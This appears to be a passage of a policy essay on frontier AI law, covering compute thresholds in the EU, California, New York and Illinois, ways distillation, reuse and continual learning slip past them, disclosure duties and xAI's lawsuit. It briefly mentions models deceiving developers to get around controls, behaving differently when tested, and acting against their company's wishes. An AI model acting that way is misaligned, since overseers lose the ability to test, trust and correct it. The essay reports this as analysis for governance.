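California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a test of company size. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding those duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

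New York's legislature first passed a different test, based partly on the cost of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The definitions in the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's almost word for word.

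Illinois copied the same two numbers in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some duties start later than the law does. The version that the state's Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives large developers until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

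| Law | Compute test | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, systemic risk presumed | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

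Only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Working out the number

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it read can estimate its pretraining compute with a standard approximation:

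$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, also called parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

A model with 200 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

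$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is just above the EU's threshold and about one-eighth of California's. The same model would have to be trained on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and $N$ should include only those. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, as Ruiloba Portilla notes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). An official who put all 117 billion into the formula would overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of about 23.

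The formula gives the cost of training with today's methods, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year. A capability that takes $C$ operations today will then take

$$\frac{C}{g^t}$$

after $t$ years, and the requirement falls tenfold when

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, quotes estimates of $g$ from 3 to 60. A tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years at 3 times a year and about seven months at 60. Patel and Han's gain of 44 times in six years works out at only 1.9 times a year. At that rate a tenfold fall would take 3.7 years, so even the bottom of Barnett's range may be too fast.

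The choice of rate makes a big practical difference. A capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take $10^{25}$ by November 2027 at the slower rate. At the faster rate, it would have taken $10^{25}$ by April 2026, before New York's and Illinois's versions of the test took effect.

Leading developers have been using more computing power every year, so a fixed computing threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses a growing number of small models that can do what frontier models did when the legislature passed the law.

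This explains why experts give opposite advice about the same kind of threshold. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$, while Barnett argues that a threshold must come down as training becomes more efficient. Raising it makes sense if legislators want to watch the few leading companies. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so the threshold has to fall as such a model takes less compute to train. California's legislature mostly chose to watch the leaders, but it acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that it might then need to legislate again.

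### Training that the count undervalues or leaves out

The three state laws expressly count compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Caputo doubted that "cumulative" compute in the EU AI Act would cover reasoning models, but the Act's explanatory text refers to all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. That seems broad enough to include reinforcement learning.

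The remaining problem is that the laws count every computing operation equally. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much computing as the original training, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimated that the same amount of additional pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

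A company that used $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on pretraining and $9 \times 10^{24}$ on reinforcement learning would have a total of $9.9 \times 10^{25}$, so California's law would not cover it. The law would cover a second company that used $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ on pretraining alone, even if its model were weaker. This distortion shrinks if developers later use much more compute on the new method, because the extra operations count toward the total. It is worst while a method is new and uses little compute, which is also when officials know least about it.

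Developers also use compute to train reward models and to write practice tasks and synthetic text, and this work may not count toward a law's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that writing the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computing equal to about 25% of its pretraining compute. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training, so a 200-billion-weight model could write 10 trillion tokens for about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train it on them. The EU counts such work, but the American state laws do not mention it, so a developer close to their threshold could move effort from training into preparing data without clearly adding to its total.

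### More computing at the time of use

A model can also get better results, without any change to its weights, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold and the revoked American federal one impose no duties based on computing done when a model is used, and the state definitions also count only training.

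Customers often decide how much of this computing to buy and which tools to connect to a model, so a developer may not know before release what its model will be able to do for a determined user with a large budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. By then a much smaller model might be able to do the task, perhaps one below every threshold.

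### Distillation and reuse

Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to train such small models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a student could keep most of the ability of a teacher trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP while using only $6 \times 10^{24}$, which is below even the EU's threshold if the count includes only the student's training. The ratio may overstate the benefit of distillation, since Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle than benchmark scores suggest.

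The state laws can cover a company without covering its student models. California requires a public report for each new "frontier model", and a student trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP doesn't meet that definition. The company would have to report on its largest model but not on the small one that most of its customers might use.

New York's legislature had tried to deal with this in an earlier bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million in computing. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would therefore have covered a leading company's own small distilled models, but not the model of a newcomer that spent $6 million copying a rival. The 2026 amendments removed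 the clause.

Developers can also save computing by starting from an older model. If a company spends $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on a model and later adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning, California counts both, and the total of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ exceeds the law's threshold. The law is less clear if one company releases the original model's weights and another downloads them and does the extra training. The total still makes the finished model a frontier model, but California defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", and neither company has used enough. Read literally, the law would leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. A court might not accept that reading, but legislators could remove the doubt by stating who is responsible.

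### Models that keep learning after release

At present, a model can use what a user puts into a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers what would happen to AI law if models' weights changed as people used them. In December 2025, when the paper was written, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned continually from ordinary use, but Cursor was already updating its code-completion model, Tab, several times a day.

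A model that keeps learning might gain a dangerous ability or lose a safeguard after its developer has tested it. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent didn't intend the change and probably can't detect it. The developer has the expertise to detect it but no longer controls the model.

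Compute thresholds are poorly suited to this because they depend on each model having a single total. Suppose a developer spends $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on a model and gives ten million customers a copy that learns separately, using $10^{20}$ FLOP each. The copies' learning adds up to $10^{27}$ FLOP, about ten times the original training, but no single copy crosses California's threshold. Adding the copies together would be reasonable if the developer merged what they had learned into one model. If they stay separate, the sum doesn't measure the compute used to train any one of the ten million slightly different models.

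Legislators also have to decide when a changed model is different enough to need a new report. California requires one for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. Each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides. The criteria can therefore change with the technology, but the company sets them. A developer that updates a model every day could compare each version with the previous day's and never find a substantial change. Comparing each version with the last one reported would prevent this, and a legislature could require that comparison without knowing how the updates work.

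Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model that took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the threshold is $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is one-third of $10^{25}$ FLOP. When the original developer changes its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, so the developer's duties continue.

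The one-third rule is easy to apply but has the same weakness as the thresholds. If another company had turned GPT-4o into o1, that company would probably have stayed well below one third. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model using more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have produced a new covered model. Because this amount was fixed, a modifier would not have needed to know how much compute was used to train the original model, but it was so large that most modifications would have fallen below it.

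### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are a poor measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using them as a filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. Epoch AI lists many of their faults but sees the same use for them.

If a filter covers a harmless model, the developer has to write a report and perhaps run some tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may look at that model until something goes wrong. This is an argument for a low threshold with light initial duties, and for heavier duties only after someone has examined the model. The EU's presumption fits this approach fairly well, because a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. California and the states that copied it have a higher and more rigid threshold.

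The evidence so far suggests that users can't make any small model powerful just by running it for long enough on each question. If they could, a filter based on training would fail. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they produced while answering. In every half-year period he examined, extra tokens helped less and less until scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher for any given number of tokens. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens to reach its score on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many, to match it.

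He describes the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but his own token counts give the lower figure. Smaller models also tend to need fewer operations for each token, so replacing training with thinking may take even less computation than the token counts imply. The trade also works better for some tasks than others. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools to help customers.

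There are reasons for caution about these results. Some flattening is unavoidable because a benchmark has a maximum score, and the number of tokens that models could use before levelling off has generally grown over time. Ruiloba Portilla also did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed a treaty built on compute thresholds. He is more worried about another route, in which developers have a model think for a long time and then train a similar-sized model on the best results. That would build the benefit of the extra computation into the new model's weights, and outsiders can't tell how much developers already do this.

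Large training runs also still seem to matter. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs. OpenAI's published training losses have since fallen much faster, which weakens the argument that thresholds should be dropped because pretraining is finished. But the published losses don't show how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better methods. Any part that came from better methods further weakens the threshold.

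### Other ways to choose developers

Under California's law, a good definition of covered developers should let developers tell before training whether it will apply to them, be simple to apply, and let outsiders check the result. A high compute threshold does reasonably well on the first two, and every alternative falls short on at least one of the three.

| Test | Accuracy | Ease of avoidance | Confidential information needed |
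|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair for large new models, poor for distilled or reused ones | Moderate, through distillation and reuse | The developer's total and how it counted |
| Capability | Potentially the best, if testers bring out everything the model can do | Moderate, by testing weakly | Access to the model, often before release |
| Revenue | Poor as a guide to models, good as a guide to who can afford compliance | Hard for an established company, easy for a rich newcomer with no sales | Little beyond ordinary accounts |
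| Spending on research or computing | Fair as a guide to what a company could build | Moderate, by relabelling costs or copying a rival | Detailed accounts, which most private companies do not publish |
| A list kept by an agency | As good as the agency's knowledge | Hard, once the agency has noticed the company | Potentially a great deal |

Capability tests measure most directly what legislators care about. They would identify a distilled model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if its training took little computing. But testers can examine a model only once it exists, so its developer can't know in advance whether the law will apply. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of models to test. For this reason, Caputo expected the EU to rely on its compute threshold, even though the Act also allows classification by capability. Test results can also be misleading.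 A developer that wants to avoid the law has an incentive to give its model too little thinking time or too few tools during the test, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. It is also a sensible way to spare small firms the heavier duties, which is how the three states use it. A revenue test alone, however, would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets. It also lags, because the states use revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a frontier model, but face only the lighter duties because it had no sales.

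Spending follows the size of the effort more closely. A test of total research spending would count the experiments a developer runs to find a better method as well as the final training runs, and it would keep working if the method changed. New York's original bill used a narrower test, counting only the cost of computing for final training runs at average published cloud prices. That kind of test weakens as chips improve. Under the bill, a model had to take more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million. Once a dollar buys more than $10^{18}$ operations, a developer can exceed the operations threshold while staying below the cost threshold.

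Unlike tests of individual models, tests based on a company's size or spending can also cover everything a leading company does, including its small distilled models and the ones it keeps for internal use. Wilf-Townsend warns, though, that continual learning would weaken these tests as well. If users make the important changes after release, a law focused on the company's conduct during training will miss them.

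An agency that keeps a list can use all of this evidence and add a company that no formula would cover. But its decisions are less predictable and often get less public scrutiny. According to Mondaq, a recent executive order by the Trump administration lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models for a voluntary federal scheme. The director may well know more about dangerous capabilities than any legislature, but developers and voters can't calculate the result in advance, and the reasons may be secret. California and New York give their officials less freedom. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's officials recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's regulators can make their own rules.

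These tests fail in different cases, so a legislature can combine them. It could keep a compute threshold that any developer can calculate, and cover all of a company's general-purpose models once one of them crosses it. That would include smaller models that leading companies distil from their own larger ones. An agency could then add other developers by name, such as a newcomer without revenue or a company that builds on someone else's weights, with published reasons and a right of appeal. The law would still miss a small group that quietly distils a leading model and sells nothing, until somebody tested the group's model.

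## Choosing what developers must disclose

After choosing which developers to cover, a legislature must decide what they have to disclose. Current requirements arose mostly from concerns about copyright, privacy and catastrophic accidents. They require developers to disclose a lot about data and safety procedures but very little about how they train their models.

### What companies already publish

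A rule that requires only what every company already publishes achieves nothing, so it helps to know what companies disclose voluntarily. The most thorough survey is an annual one led from Stanford. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a fact about the company or its main model, such as the size of the training data, and a company gets one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then reply with corrections or new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into replying.

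IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions. Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. The next lowest averages were 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the data, computing and other resources that go into a model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

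The fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, and the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost an average of about 14.

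The individual answers are better evidence because they don't depend on the scoring. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company gave that information for its newer model. So some companies became more secretive, though probably by much less than 17 points. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December.

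Only three of the Index's 100 indicators directly cover training methods: the stages of training, the objective at each stage and access to the code. About half the companies disclosed the stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions, and only IBM released code for training its model. Another Stanford survey, reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), similarly found that developers release most models without the training code. Researchers have concentrated on the early stages of training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), for example, applied 24 of the Index's indicators to successive model releases but counted only disclosures about pretraining, leaving out evidence about later fine-tuning and alignment.

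Companies score better on other questionnaires. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act, with an average score of 64%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, scored 31 out of 42 (74%). The two surveys cover different things, but their results are consistent with companies providing better documentation for the models they give away than for the ones they sell.

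Some companies give better reasons than others for withholding information. The same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property appears in Anthropic's entries for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued more specifically that an exact figure for training compute, combined with a model's design and a summary of its data, could help rivals work out its methods. Legislators should take that argument seriously, because they tend to consider each disclosure separately and may miss what competitors could learn from all of them together.

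IBM shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for experiments to choose training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. This breakdown would be useful to anyone drafting a threshold, since a law that counted only the final pretraining run would have included just a fifth of the spending. But IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about their suppliers, and it is not competing to build the most capable model, so its example doesn't show that OpenAI could disclose as much without losing anything.

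### The duties in California and the European Union

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whatever the developer's size. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a summary of its training data before releasing a system or substantially modifying one. The law's current wording, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), lists 12 items:

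1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range or an estimate.
4. The types of data points, meaning the kinds of labels or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics.
5. Whether the data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain.
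6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used, or continuously uses, synthetic data.

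The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, as well as defence systems available only to federal bodies. It defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, so its disclosure requirements cover post-training data. They don't cover rewards, so a developer could answer all 12 questions fully without mentioning that it had used reinforcement learning.

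The European Union requires developers to disclose some information to the public and some to the authorities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers name their main public datasets, describe licensed and user data in general terms, and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, normally the top 10% by volume of content. They must also identify the models that generated their synthetic data if those models are on the market, which could reveal distillation. Some answers are very coarse. For example, the template's middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the training data of all the largest models falls into the range above it.

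The AI Act's technical documentation covers training methods in much more detail. An annex requires providers to describe their training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the computing and energy used. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their testing and, where applicable, their alignment and fine-tuning. This file isn't public, but the provider keeps it and gives it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement but not from the public summary. The code of practice that many providers have signed encourages them to consider publishing parts of their documentation but can't require it.

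California's SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text that AGORA reproduces sets out several duties:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers its use of recognised standards, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its reviews before release or extensive internal use, and its use of outside assessors. It also covers updates, the security of unreleased weights, responses to incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.
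- The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under the framework.
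- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must send that office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

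Critical safety incidents include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

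The 30-day rule on frameworks addresses a problem that researchers had already noticed. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines changes that frontier developers made to their safety frameworks without disclosing them. No comparable rule applies to training, so a company may not have to mention that it has replaced its whole system of rewards, even though it may have to explain publicly why it rewrote a sentence in its framework.

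| Law | What the public learns about data | What the public learns about training methods | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | A summary covering 12 items | Whether the developer modified the data or used synthetic data | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | A summary by type of source, with the main web domains | Little beyond the origin of synthetic data | On request, training techniques, design choices, aims and computing |
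| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing, unless a company includes it in its safety framework or report | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |

This imbalance has a political explanation. Authors, photographers and privacy groups know they have an interest in training data, and some have lawyers. Few people know what a reward model is, and nobody owns the copyright in one. The imbalance matters because two developers could start with identical data and build models that behave quite differently.

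### What readers learn from a data notice

OpenAI's notice under AB 2013 shows how little disclosure the law can produce in practice. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the notice lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people, and data from users. These are all the main kinds of training data available to such a company. Confirmation that OpenAI uses user data may be useful, but novelists can't tell from the notice whether their books were included, and researchers can't use it to compare OpenAI's data mixture with Google's.

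In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens. Some of them also work on the Transparency Index, so their criticism comes from people who want more disclosure. They identify three fallacies, which they describe as gaps between what policymakers hope for and what disclosure rules deliver.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. A novelist who wants to protect a book needs to be able to ask whether it was in the training data and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. AB 2013 only requires developers to state whether their datasets contain any protected material, and for a model trained on a large part of the web the answer is bound to be yes. An auditor who wants to know whether the data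 represents the population needs a large random sample of the data, and a description of its sources is not a substitute.

A legislator worried about discrimination would learn more from tests of the finished model and an account of what the developer did about bias than from even complete access to the training data. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can correct for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

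The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can make companies do. Supporters of AI disclosure often cite American nutrition labels as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up on random sampling. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Enforcement will probably rely on the state's general law against unfair competition, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

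That figure is far smaller than what candid disclosure could cost a developer. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure law to avoid giving copyright owners evidence against itself. Higher fines would help, but only fines on the scale of copyright damages would remove the incentive. A legislature could instead bar claimants from using the notices in court. Companies would then write more candid notices, but authors would lose much of the benefit that the law was meant to give them.

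The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing anything with it, a problem that Fung, Graham and Weil's action cycle describes. OpenAI's five broad categories give people little to act on.

Developers were also slow to adopt Europe's more detailed template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss public model Apertus. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. By March 2026, five months before the Commission could begin to issue fines, they had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They reasonably conclude that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. However, the small teams had less to hide because they had chosen to work in the open from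 the start.

Orr objects that the European template, even if every company filled it in perfectly, would list the contents of training data but give little idea of why the developer chose them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know what determines which pages those programs fetch first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. He also complains that dataset documentation usually turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story afterwards, which hides where the developer might have chosen differently.

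Orr is right that reasons matter. DeepSeek's explanation of why R1 reasons in the first person is more revealing than most data summaries. But reasons are easy to invent. If companies already tidy up their accounts of what they did, they will tidy up even more when required to explain why they did it, and inspectors can't check a motive against a log file. It would be safer to require records made at the time, such as the instructions given to the people who label data or the rules used to discard web pages. Those documents contain many of the reasons he is looking for, and a company can't easily rewrite them for the public later.

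### xAI's case against the data law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company makes two main arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out. One is that making a company reveal trade secrets takes its property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to do without compensation. The other is that a compulsory notice is compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* adds that the suit also relies on the Fourteenth Amendment.

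xAI's trade-secret argument has some force. Developers work hard to find good data, and a competitor who learned exactly where it came from could skip much of the search. Patel and Han estimate that better data improved the efficiency of pretraining 12-fold, which suggests how valuable such knowledge could be. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. If a notice as vague as OpenAI's satisfies the law, it's hard to see which trade secret xAI would lose by complying.

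In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state would not rule out taking action against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But he found the property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To win, xAI may have to describe to the court, presumably in private, a specific secret that the law would force it to publish.

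The judge denied xAI an injunction, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An injunction required a greater likelihood. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Orr wrote in late October that it was still appealing.

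Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws even if the company loses its case. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, written by campaigners who filed a brief defending AB 2013 with 18 other organisations, predicts that a First Amendment victory for the company would become a model for attacks on SB 53 and similar laws. The free-speech lawyers at Columbia University's Knight Institute also took California's side in July. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly.

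Since a 1985 US Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, governments have had fairly wide freedom to make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. In 2024, however, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. Requiring a developer to disclose how many tokens it used is therefore probably easier to defend in court than requiring it to describe its approach to fairness. SB 53's frameworks, in which companies describe how they think about risk, could be more open to legal challenge than AB 2013's list.

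California's best defence of AB 2013 in court is that the law requires very little disclosure, which is also the best criticism of it outside court. A legislature that wants more useful answers without giving developers a stronger trade-secret claim can ask narrower factual questions, or have developers disclose the sensitive parts to an authority instead of the public.

### Disclosing methods and internal progress

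AB 2013, SB 53's transparency reports and the EU's duties apply only when a company releases something. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. A company could use a powerful model internally for a year to improve its successors without publishing a transparency report on it. The model would appear only in the confidential summaries, and only if the company had assessed the risk.

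This gap matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. METR argued in January 2025 that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it may act against the company's wishes while it has access to the company's computers. Officials who read only reports on released models would have learned about the three unreleased models in Anthropic's loss curve months late.

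Some proposals for closing the gap come from people who disagree about how much to regulate AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of much AI regulation, wrote a joint article for *Time* in October 2024. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model in development first reached a major new capability, and to publish the goals or rules of behaviour they were trying to train into their models. They also asked for published arguments that a model is safe, and for whistleblower protections. None of these measures would require a company to explain how it achieved a capability.

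A rule on methods and internal progress could ask for several facts, and each has its own weakness:

| Fact | Why the public would want it | What rivals gain | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing spent on each stage of training | To see whether thresholds and tests still fit current methods | A hint about where to invest | By moving costs between categories |
| Gap between the best internal model and the best released one | To know how much warning they are getting | Knowledge of who is ahead | By choosing a test on which the gap looks small |
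| Share of research work that AI performs | To judge whether progress may speed up | A little, since they have their own figures | By counting lines of code instead of results |
| What the training process rewards, in general terms | To know what the company was trying to produce | Some insight into its priorities | By describing aims and leaving out compromises |

The gap between internal and released models is probably the item most valuable to officials and the most dangerous to publish. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race suggests that a company that learns it is three months behind a rival may cut its safety testing to catch up. Publishing the gap late or reporting it only to an authority would reduce this effect. The authority could warn the public if the gap became alarming.

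The split of computing between training stages is better suited to immediate publication. Cursor has already disclosed such a comparison for Composer 1.5, apparently without helping anyone copy its work. A law could require every large developer to report the split every six months, rather than only when it releases a model, in broad bands such as under 10%, 10 to 50% or over 50% of total training compute. With such reports, legislators in 2025 would have known whether the kind of training used for o1 was still a small addition or already took up most of the compute.

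Companies will start managing any such measure once they have to publish it. If a high share of research done by AI attracts inspectors, staff will find reasons to count some of it as human work. A legislature can limit this by asking for two or three related measures, which are harder to distort consistently, and by requiring companies to keep the same definitions from one report to the next.

### An example: training on written reasoning

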